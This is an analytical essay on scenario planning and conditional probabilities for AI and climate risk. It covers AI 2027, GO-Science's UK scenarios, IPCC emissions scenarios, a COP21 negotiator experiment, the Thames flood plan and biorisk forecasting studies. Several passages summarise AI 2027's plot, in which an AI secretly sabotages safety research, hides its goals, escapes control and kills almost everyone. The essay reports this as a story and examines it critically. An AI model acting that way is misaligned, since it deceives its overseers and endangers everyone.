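The probabilities of the UK scenarios need not add up to 100 per cent, because the scenarios do not exclude one another. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each. An analyst who wanted to assign probabilities could start with the three rates of progress, which are at least roughly mutually exclusive.

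### The Brookings critique

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) criticise what they call "futurethink", the use of fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies. They see why officials turned to it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but thought such a plot very unlikely and did not act. Scenarios force people to consider events that they would otherwise treat as impossible.

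When scenarios come without probabilities, readers still estimate their own. Montgomery and Nelson warn that when an agency commissions a scenario about a particular threat, the threat starts to seem more likely simply because someone has described it. Officials who receive several scenarios may still base their thinking on one, especially if it is frightening, whatever its probability.

In 1960, 90 per cent of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Planning for a surprise attack encouraged the US government to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental launch more likely. Fiction has also influenced policy. President Bill Clinton increased spending on defences against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller with a biologically implausible premise. The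 spending may have been worthwhile anyway, but the novel was a poor reason for it.

Montgomery and Nelson recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future". Writers should avoid assuming sudden technical breakthroughs, or that governments or their enemies will adopt AI quickly and without mistakes. The advice about breakthroughs has proved too restrictive. In 2020, it would probably have ruled out a scenario in which AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem within six years. The advice about adoption has held up better. GO-Science reports that in 2026, when AI already surpassed experts in some fields, only about one in four British firms used it.

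They want officials to keep using scenarios, because they think it is better to examine several imagined futures than to let familiar ones shape policy unnoticed. They praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which showed that hospitals could not cope with a surge of patients and that state and federal officials disagreed about policy. Those weaknesses were worth fixing even if nobody ever released smallpox.

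### Testing a plan against scenarios

GO-Science describes its scenarios as tools for testing policies, and CFG, a European think tank, calls its own AI scenarios "not predictive". By this standard, a scenario that exposes a weakness in a plan is useful even if it never happens.

The minister could use these scenarios to test the plan to harden hospital and water networks. The smaller package of repairs may be enough in Slow Burn, where defences generally keep pace with attackers, and in Augmented Growth, where AI helps defenders stop most large attacks. The case for full hardening is stronger in Open Frontier, where states and criminals can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. It is also stronger in Transformation Economy, where each successful attack does more damage because organisations have rushed to build AI into critical infrastructure.

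In Take-Off, the AI already controls critical systems, so a plan to keep intruders out would miss the main danger. The minister could not have learned from a forecast of 15 per cent that the plan relied on the attacker being outside the network. Engineers could add a way to run pumps and hospital equipment by hand, which would help in most of the five scenarios. This is a *robust option*, a policy that does acceptably well in all or most of the scenarios considered.

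The planners' defence is convincing for manual controls. But the minister also has to choose between the smaller package and full hardening, and that choice depends on whether the future will look more like Slow Burn or Open Frontier. The stress test shows why this matters, but not which scenario is more likely. The minister needs at least a rough estimate of that, and if the analysts don't provide one, the minister may rely on the most memorable scenario instead.

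### What AI 2027 claimed

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known example of a single detailed scenario about AI. It begins in mid-2025 and follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its AI has almost automated coding, and China steals a copy. By December the AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep AI under control, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down.

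The story then splits into two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, AI is effectively running the world by 2030 and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design and manages, with some luck, to build AI that does what people want.

In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland said that he and his co-authors tried to make the broad outline of their scenario (the timing, the loss of control and the government's involvement) match what they thought most likely, but had to invent many details they considered improbable. He remembered giving the AI's exact goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He also thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Yet almost everyone dies in the ending they thought more likely, and readers can't tell from the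 plot which events they believed in and which they added to complete the story.

A scenario built by choosing the most likely event at every point can still be unrealistic. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer using this method would always leave it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or 67 per cent. A realistic scenario therefore has to contain some surprises, even though critics can object that each one is improbable.

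The authors also tried to write a happy ending in which developers had plenty of time to make AI safe, but they could not think of believable political events that would give developers more than a few months. They discovered this by writing the scenario in detail, and a table of scores would not have shown it. This is useful for officials to know, although it may partly reflect the limits of the authors' imagination.

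### How the dates changed

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives its authors' past estimates of when AGI would arrive. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows each author's median estimate, the date by which he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AGI would exist.

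| Date of estimate | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 (first draft begun) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

When Kokotajlo and a co-author began writing the scenario, their median dates for AGI were 11 years apart. The story could have only one set of dates, and it used Kokotajlo's. By the time it was published, neither had a median of 2027, though both still thought 2027 was close to the most likely single year. Someone who thinks AGI could arrive soon but might take decades will have a median later than their most likely year, because the distant years hold so much of the probability.

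Many journalists missed this distinction. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained about several articles on its new forecasts, including one in the Guardian with the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Some articles compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change, and some attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The business magazine Inc. reported that an expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, although this happens only in the scenario's worse ending, and in 2030.

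*AI 2027* stressed its authors' uncertainty several times, so the journalists deserve much of the blame. But the title included a year, and Lifland told AXRP that this contributed to a stronger focus on dates than the authors had expected. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander had rewritten the scenario's drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this contributed a great deal to its success. If Montgomery and Nelson are right about vivid detail, the rewriting probably also made the story seem more certain than its authors were.

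In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and described it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". The title still contains a year, but readers can at least tell from the word "plan" that the scenario is a recommendation.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters had a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously. In 2021 he wrote an essay imagining the years up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten later said read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and people remember the essay because it turned out well. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found the scenario's predictions for the middle of that year "substantially vindicated" and judged the world to be only about a month behind them. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated their own scenario less favourably, estimating that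 progress in 2025 ran at 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

The most detailed criticism concerned the forecasting model published with the story. A blogger called titotal and a reader named Peter Johnson found problems in it. Lifland accepted some of their points and corrected the model. This was one reason he moved his median for AGI in July 2025 from 2031 to 2033. But he rejected titotal's broader argument that this kind of exercise has little value.

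The story did not come from the model, so the corrections undermined it less than they might seem to. Lifland told AXRP that the team made the timing forecasts late in the project, when changing the dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team used the forecasts mainly to explain what it already believed. Readers who had assumed the dates came from the model therefore had less reason to trust them than they thought, even before the corrections.

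Many other readers disagreed with the scenario but thought it worth reading, which pleased the authors. Lifland was more disappointed that few people responded with good scenarios of their own. The authors had hoped others would argue with the scenario and build on it. Without other scenarios of similar quality, AI 2027 was easier to mistake for a forecast.

### AI 2027 and events up to late 2026

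In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues compared the scenario with events again and found that progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. The rise from 65 per cent may not mean that progress had sped up, because they had dropped some older predictions from the list. AI would automate coding in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 per cent.

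They thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software go 1.5 times as fast by then. The group's November estimate was 1.7 times, though the real figure probably reached 1.5 later than in the scenario. The scenario also put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the measured gap was about four months.

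The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China brings its AI companies together in one national project and makes acquiring computing power a priority. As far as the authors could tell, neither had happened. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the fictional OpenBrain. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI. The survey they used showed no increase, though they suspected it was a poor measure.

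This is a good record for such a specific story, even allowing for the authors having graded it themselves. However, most of the predictions they have graded so far continued trends that were already visible in April 2025. The claims that alarmed people are about later events: that AI will go from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, that it will hide its goals, and that governments will fail to stop it. The scenario could be wrong about all of these even if it is right about 2026.

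The committee's vote in the story would make a good exercise for a real government, even if its officials expect to face such a decision in 2035 rather than 2027. In the exercise, a company reports that its best model may be sabotaging safety research, a foreign rival is a few months behind, and someone has to decide whether to slow down. Officials could work out now who would make that decision and what evidence they would need.

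## What climate assessment shows about scenarios without probabilities

Climate scientists have been giving governments sets of scenarios without probabilities for more than 25 years, which is long enough to see how people use and misuse them.

### How climate scientists split the question

How much the world warms by 2100 depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and on how strongly the climate responds. Climate assessments treat these separately. Researchers write several emissions scenarios with different assumptions about population, technology and policy, without saying how likely any of them is. Climate modellers then estimate how much warming would follow from each scenario and report it as a range. Each range is a conditional estimate, because it holds only if emissions follow that path.

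*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest set of seven scenarios. Modelling groups around the world will run the same seven so that others can compare the results, and the IPCC will draw on them in its next assessment. The largest models have not finished running, but Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran all seven through 841 versions of a simpler model, which scientists had adjusted to match the warming observed so far. The table gives the median warming by 2100, relative to 1850–1900, and the range covering the middle 90 per cent of results.

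| Scenario | Emissions | Median (°C) | Range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | 3.3 | 2.6–4.4 |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.8 | 2.1–4.0 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9 | 2.2–3.9 |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.3 | 1.7–3.3 |
| Low | Cuts meant to keep warming likely below 2°C | 1.8 | 1.3–2.7 |
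| Low-to-negative | Later cuts, then large removals from the air | 1.7 | 1.2–2.5 |
| Very low | Fastest plausible cuts | 1.6 | 1.1–2.5 |

The ranges overlap a good deal. Warming of 2.7°C is within the range for five of the seven scenarios, so a world that cut its emissions sharply could still warm that much. The difference between the Medium and Low medians, 1.1°C, is roughly how much warming stronger policies would be expected to prevent.

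Scenarios without probabilities suit a negotiator deciding how far to cut emissions. She wants to know what each emissions path would lead to, and a probability for each path would partly be a forecast of her own decision. Such scenarios are less helpful to an engineer designing a sea wall, who can't choose the world's emissions and so needs some idea of which path the world will take.

### The 2001 exchange

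The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, published in 2000, contained 40 scenarios from six modelling teams. The IPCC called them all "equally valid", gave them no probabilities and said that none was a best guess.

In the journal *Nature* in 2001, Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected to presenting scenarios without probabilities. He argued that people who had to judge the risk of dangerous warming would assign probabilities to the scenarios whether or not the experts did. He thought the experts' probabilities would be subjective but still better than other people's guesses.

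Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the report, replied that July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that natural scientists can often estimate a probability by repeating a measurement and counting the results, but nobody can rerun the century to count how often countries turn to coal. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely.

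Two climate scientists provided an example of Schneider's point that same month. They wanted to calculate the probability of different amounts of warming, but the IPCC's report gave no probabilities for emissions, so they treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. The choice was understandable, but it made the answer depend on how many scenarios of each kind the modelling teams had happened to write. If 10 out of 40 scenarios lead to dangerous warming, equal weights put the probability of dangerous warming at 25 per cent. If one team then adds ten more versions of the same high-emissions story, the probability rises to 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent, although nothing about the world has changed.

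The engineer has the same problem today. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 at about 25 per cent in the Medium scenario and 60 per cent in the High one. If the engineer considers only those two scenarios and thinks they are equally likely, he gets 42.5 per cent. If he thinks Medium is nine times as likely as High, he gets 28.5 per cent. The 14-point difference comes entirely from weights he had to make up.

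The lack of frequencies is a fairly weak reason to withhold probabilities from scenarios, since people give sensible probabilities for elections, which cannot be rerun either. A better reason is that people react to forecasts, so a warning of high emissions might lead governments to cut them. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, thought such behaviour largely impossible to predict, but still saw plenty of scope to combine scenarios with conditional probabilities.

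### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The best-known climate scenario, RCP8.5, dates from 2011. Its 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) explains how people came to misread the scenario.

When researchers chose RCP8.5, global emissions had grown by 30 per cent in ten years and clean energy was expensive. They wanted a pathway for the high end of the "baseline" scenarios, which assume no new efforts to limit climate change, and RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of those available. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Other baselines were just as plausible and had far lower emissions.

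The energy modellers who wrote the scenarios knew that RCP8.5 showed where the world could go without climate policy, but many of the climate scientists who used it took it to show where the world would go. By 2019 a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts had used RCP8.5, and Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, noted that people often called it "business as usual". The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, found the same label in both scientific and popular writing. Someone who read about crop losses "under business as usual" would have expected those losses, even though the emissions behind them were near the top of the published range.

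This is close to what Schneider had feared, except that many of the people who supplied the bad probability were scientists. Preventing it did not require a precise figure. Researchers could have written "near the top of the scenarios without climate policy" beside every chart, which would have discouraged people from treating RCP8.5 as the expected outcome. A scenario's position among published scenarios is not a probability, for the same reason that counting the 40 scenarios did not produce one.

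### Criticism and defence

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, which assumed that people would turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil ran short. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that it was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. They also recommended assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios.

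Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in a paper summarised by TABLE, a food systems research platform. According to that summary, RCP8.5 matched total emissions between 2005 and 2020 better than the other three pathways of its generation, and was a good match for current and stated policies up to 2050. But emissions pathways differ little in their first decades, so a good match by 2020 is weak evidence about 2100. Both sides could have been right, because the critics were mainly worried about RCP8.5's assumptions about coal use later in the century.

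A better defence of extreme scenarios is that they are useful for stress tests. Van Vuuren and colleagues want their High scenario to help answer questions such as whether severe warming could push ice sheets or forests past a tipping point, and how far known ways of adapting would still work. The scenario doesn't have to be likely for this purpose. An engineer can properly use RCP8.5 to test whether a dam would hold, as long as he doesn't present the resulting flood to the town as a forecast.

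Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) objected to adding probabilities. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, they replied to Hausfather and Peters that a single set of best-estimate probabilities could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty and lead to costly adjustments if the world developed differently. For example, a port that built for the most probable sea level might have to rebuild. This is a good argument against planning for only one future, but people can use probabilities without doing that. If the port's owners think an extreme rise has a 5 per cent chance, they can still build for it when a failure would cost enough, as the break-even calculation shows.

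The IPCC's sixth assessment, published from 2021, kept a successor to RCP8.5 called SSP5-8.5. It still gave its scenarios no probabilities, but its volume on physical science said that the likelihood of such high emissions was considered low, given recent developments in the energy sector. It added that nobody could rule out the scenario's greenhouse gas concentrations, because a warming planet might absorb less carbon than expected. "Low" was not a term from the IPCC's likelihood scale, so readers could not turn it into a number, but it told them more about likelihood than the IPCC had in 2000.

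### The high end in 2026

Van Vuuren and colleagues went further in April 2026, writing that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cited the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Their High scenario emits 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. In the same model, it leads to 3.3°C of warming, compared with about 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5. They also raised the low end of the emissions range, because emissions have not fallen as the most optimistic older scenarios required.

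Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* quotes a celebratory post of 17 May in which President Donald Trump claimed that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. But the scenarios came from an international research project, and its members had not withdrawn a forecast, because RCP8.5 was never meant to be one. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios*, called this kind of reaction "bad faith BS" and pointed out that scientists write new scenarios for every round of modelling. He is right about the science, though people who had heard for ten years that RCP8.5 was "business as usual" had some excuse for thinking that scientists had changed their forecast.

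The same misreading can make climate policy look too successful. Expected warming under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than in SSP5-8.5, but Hausfather and colleagues attribute only about 0.7°C of that difference to real progress from policy and cheaper technology. They compare current policies with the average baseline, which led to about 3.5°C. The other 1°C is the difference between a worst case and an average one. They admit that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

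The new scenarios are harder to misread. They have plain names, none is called "business as usual", and Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario. They still give no probabilities, because the available methods require subjective judgements that many of their peers don't share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and expect people to consider High and Very Low less likely than the scenarios in between. This rough ranking by probability would help more readers if it appeared beside the charts that people copy.

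*The apocalypse machine rolls on*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, complains that without a formal assessment of plausibility, nobody can tell how van Vuuren and colleagues picked the "highest plausible scenario". This is a fair criticism of the method. They concede that plausibility is subjective, but they were confident enough in their judgement to drop SSP5-8.5, so they could probably say something about how likely the High scenario is.

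Very high temperatures are still possible with a lower High scenario. The *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, the programme that coordinates the modelling, states that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Hausfather puts the chance of reaching 4°C by then at about 3 per cent even in the Medium scenario. An official who read only that scientists had dropped the worst case could easily miss this.

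The ranges also depend on assumptions that readers may not notice. All seven scenarios assume that climate change does no damage to economies or farming. They leave this damage out because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate it, and would otherwise count it twice. The assumption is least realistic in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

### How negotiators responded to a range

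In *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) tested how officials respond to a conditional range. They interviewed 217 policymakers representing more than 100 countries at COP21, the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. About half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

The interviewers first asked each participant to assume that countries would carry out their existing pledges, and to give a probability for each of four ranges of warming by 2100: below 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C, and above 4°C. Participants thought 2 to 3°C most likely, followed closely by 3 to 4°C. The median probability for warming below 2°C was 8 per cent. Only 18 per cent of participants gave probabilities that added up to 100 per cent, so the researchers rescaled the rest.

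The interviewers then showed participants one particular path, in which global emissions stayed roughly constant after 2030, and the warming that 30 climate models projected for it. Each participant saw one of three charts, chosen at random:

- a box covering the middle 90 per cent of the projections, with a line at the mean
- the same box, with a dot for each model that fell outside it
- the same box, with a dot for every model.

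Participants then gave their four probabilities again, this time taking the emissions path as given.

About 19 per cent of participants adopted the models' results almost exactly, and 61 per cent moved towards them, but 18 per cent did not change any of their four answers. Bosetti and colleagues measured the gap between two sets of probabilities by squaring the difference for each temperature range, adding the squares and taking the square root. The average gap between participants' first answers and the models was 0.41. Their second answers were 0.32 from the models and 0.21 from their own first answers, so they gave the models some weight, but less than they gave their initial views.

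The chart with a dot for every model reduced this effect. Participants who saw it were more likely to move their answers towards the models in every temperature range except above 4°C. Showing only the outlying models made no difference. Perhaps readers see 30 dots as separate estimates but take a box to be a single one. But only about 70 people saw each chart, and the benefit was clear only when the researchers counted how many answers had moved closer to the models. The benefit was not statistically significant when they measured the overall gap between the answers and the models.

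In May 2016 the researchers repeated the experiment with European MBA students who had spent months preparing to play national delegates in a mock negotiation. (The paper gives the number of students as both 140 and 113.) The students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but were less confident in them. They moved further towards the models' results, and a quarter adopted them almost exactly. The type of chart made no significant difference to the students, so the researchers would have missed its effect on policymakers if they had tested only students. Much of the evidence about how to present uncertainty comes from experiments on online volunteers, and analysts should be just as careful about applying it to policymakers.

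Todesco's summary for Bocconi University, *It's Hard to Affect Policymakers with Climate Science Information*, is too harsh in saying that the policymakers hardly let the science change their beliefs. Negotiators' beliefs stayed further from the models' results than other policymakers' did, but negotiators may have been reluctant to contradict their countries' positions. In an early draft of their paper, Bosetti and colleagues wrote that it was rational for anyone but a climate scientist or someone with private information to adopt the models' results. In the version prepared for publication, they accepted that people who knew about disputes over the forecasts could reasonably give more weight to their own views. Climate models also share methods and may share errors, so the spread of results from 30 models is not quite a probability distribution.

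The early draft suggested another explanation. Some participants may not have accepted the emissions path as given, and may have answered the easier question of how much warming they really expected. If so, they treated a conditional estimate as a forecast. An analyst could check for this by asking officials to repeat the condition before they use the number.

The experiment measured participants' beliefs during an interview and did not track what they did afterwards. The Paris conference adopted the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, although the median participant gave warming of less than 2°C only an 8 per cent chance. The goal and the estimate are compatible, because the question assumed existing pledges and the goal was a reason to go beyond them. But nobody could have predicted the agreement from the delegates' probabilities.

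### A flood plan built on a range

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, had to plan defences for the Thames estuary without knowing how fast the sea would rise. The Thames Barrier and the walls and gates around it protect more than a million people in and near London. For the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the government approved in 2012, the agency's planners considered increases in the highest water levels of between about 0.9 and 2.7 metres by 2100, instead of relying on a single most likely figure. They worked out how large an increase each set of defences could cope with.

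Maintaining and improving the existing defences made sense across the whole range, so the agency could start at once. It could put off the most expensive decision, whether and where to build a new barrier, for several decades. In the meantime it would monitor the sea level and the condition of the walls, and review the plan regularly.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose the existing defences can cope with another 60 centimetres of water, and a new barrier takes 25 years to plan and build. If the water rises by 1 centimetre a year, the defences will be adequate for 60 years and the government has 35 years to decide. At 2 centimetres a year, they will be adequate for 30 years and the government has only five years to decide. Planners don't need to know today which rate is more likely, as long as they measure the rate and are ready to decide earlier. The agency did something similar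 in 2023, when it brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upriver of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

The planners used probabilities where they had records, such as for how often storms push high tides up the estuary, and avoided them only for how fast the climate would change. One case, with its hardest decision still to come, does not prove that the method is better than planning with probabilities, but unlike the Paris experiment, it shows a government acting on a range.

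### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI analysts can easily copy the first half of the climate method by writing scenarios without likelihoods, as GO-Science did. They can also learn from RCP8.5 and label an extreme scenario as extreme wherever it appears. The distinction between the negotiator and the engineer also applies to AI. An American president can influence how fast the leading companies develop AI. A minister who wants to protect hospitals probably can't, and so needs a probability for each rate of progress more than the president does.

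The second half of the method is much harder to copy. Climate models are based on well-understood physics, and scientists can check them against more than 150 years of temperature records. Nobody has a comparable model that turns an AI capability into an amount of harm. The minister's analyst is giving her judgement when she puts the chance of an attack at 45 per cent if agents can break into control systems unaided. A range beside an AI scenario has far weaker support than the range in a climate projection, even though the two may look alike.

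Forecasts don't change how much heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps. With AI, people can react to forecasts at every stage. Utilities repair their systems after a warning, and criminals look for other targets. Separating human choices from their consequences therefore removes much less of the uncertainty about AI than about the climate.

Climate scenarios can also stay in use for longer than AI scenarios. The set behind the IPCC's sixth assessment relied on data that ended in 2015, and by 2021 several of the years it projected had already passed. That was awkward but tolerable, because energy systems change slowly. GO-Science had to replace its AI scenarios in less than three years, after one of their extremes became obsolete.

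The Thames plan depends on having decades of warning. AI may give much less. In May 2026, for example, METR measured a model that had almost reached the level experts expected by the end of the year. If hardening the water networks takes two years, a minister who waits until AI agents can break in will leave the networks exposed for two years, and one who starts six months earlier will still leave them exposed for 18 months. A plan for AI would have to use earlier and less reliable signs as its triggers, so the minister would sometimes spend the money unnecessarily.

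## Estimating risk under stated conditions

A conditional estimate can help an official more than a forecast can, even without a science like climate physics behind it. Suppose two analysts each tell a minister there is a 20 per cent chance of a major attack by the end of 2030. One thinks hardening the hospital and water networks would cut the chance to 10 per cent, and the other thinks only to 19 per cent. Hardening costs £200 million and an attack would cost £10 billion, so the expected saving is £1 billion if the first analyst is right and £100 million if the second is. The minister should pay for the work only in the first case, but cannot tell which case it is from the forecast the analysts share.

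Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly for this reason. They recommend asking how the pace of AI progress would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements, and using scenario planning to find the questions worth asking. They think senior officials will have to insist on forecasts, because planners rarely start using them on their own.

### Observing a condition and bringing it about

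A conditional estimate can describe the risk if we observe that a condition holds, or the risk if we make it hold. The two can differ enough to reverse a decision. In an invented example, criminals have threatened 200 of a country's 1,000 utilities, and most of those 200 have hired a security firm. The table shows how many utilities suffered an attack over the next year.

| Utilities | With a firm | Of which attacked | Without a firm | Of which attacked |
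|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 150 | 30 (20%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Not threatened | 50 | 1 (2%) | 750 | 30 (4%) |
| All | 200 | 31 (15.5%) | 800 | 50 (6.25%) |

Attackers hit 15.5 per cent of the utilities that had a security firm and 6.25 per cent of those that did not. Knowing that a utility has hired a firm should therefore raise our estimate of its risk, because threatened utilities are more likely to hire one. But a firm halves the risk for threatened and unthreatened utilities alike, so a minister who read the bottom row of the table as the effect of hiring firms would cancel a programme that works. If the government paid for firms at all 1,000 utilities, we would expect 56 attacks a year, compared with 112 if no utility had one.

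Statisticians write the first kind of risk as P(attack | firm) and the second as P(attack | do(firm)). The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the second. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) includes do-calculus in its review of methods that AI risk modellers could use.

In this example the analyst can find the effect by comparing threatened utilities that have a firm with threatened utilities that don't. In practice she may not know which utilities criminals have threatened. A randomised trial would solve this problem, because chance would decide which utilities got a firm.

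The minister cannot set the pace of AI progress, so it is enough to know how much risk to expect at each pace. Deciding whether to harden the networks requires knowing what the hardening itself would change.

### A study of AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that used conditional estimates. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change under 13 scenarios for what AI could do.

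The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent for the year. The median rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

The experts also estimated how safeguards would change the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This pair of figures is the more useful one for officials, because governments can bring about those safeguards but cannot easily control what AI is able to do.

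The break-even calculation shows what the safeguards might be worth. At £2 million a life, 100,000 deaths are a loss of £200 billion, so cutting the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points would save an expected £1.7 billion a year across all the countries affected. That figure applies only if AI has already become capable enough to help half of non-experts. If an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that, the expected saving in this scenario is £170 million a year. The safeguards' total value could be higher, because they might also do some good if AI turned out less capable, but quoting £1.7 billion without the condition would still be a great exaggeration.

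### The missing probability

People who repeat a conditional estimate often leave out how likely the condition is. The epidemic study's figures give a hint. If one person held both median views, the 0.3 per cent baseline would have to be an average of 1.5 per cent, if AI passed the virology test, and some lower risk if it did not. Even if the lower risk were zero, that person could give the test result a probability of at most 20 per cent. If the lower risk were 0.2 per cent, the probability would be about 8 per cent. (This is only a rough check, since medians for different questions need not fit together like one person's answers.)

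Most participants expected that no AI model would match top virologists until after 2030. But the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives this finding in its abstract, straight after the 1.5 per cent estimate, so that readers can see the condition was no longer hypothetical.

The condition got less attention in the press. Perrigo (2025), in the *Time* magazine column *In the Loop*, opened by telling readers that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. The experts had estimated the risk in 2028 with and without a certain test result, and the fivefold difference is between those two estimates (1.5 and 0.3), not between 2025 and 2024.

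It is also unclear whether officials should have switched from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent as soon as a model passed. The experts may have pictured an AI with many other abilities that they expected to arrive at about the same time. If so, part of the increase in their estimate came from those other abilities, and a model that passed early without them would be less dangerous than 1.5 per cent implied. A company also could not bring the risk back to 0.3 per cent by training its model to fail the test, because the other abilities would remain.

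### What happened when researchers tested the condition

Later work suggests that the test was an imperfect guide. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. Of those with only the internet, 6.6 per cent completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who also had AI. The difference was not statistically significant.

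In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists predicted 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, which was further from the actual result than the superforecasters' 8 and 16 per cent, but the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

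After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The survey used a slightly different definition of the event and different participants from the earlier study, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would have to show to change the forecasters' minds. If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median estimate of the risk would be 0.7 per cent. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3 per cent. These conditions are more useful than a test score for advising an official, because researchers in such a trial give people AI and measure what changes, so a positive result would be evidence of what AI causes. The forecasters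 also gave their estimates in advance, so an official who sees a new result can look up what they thought it would mean.

The trial used models that were more than a year old by late 2026, so it does not rule out that AI available then helps novices. The forecasters expected a success rate of only 7 per cent with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026. But forecasters have often underestimated test scores, so repeating the trial would be worthwhile.

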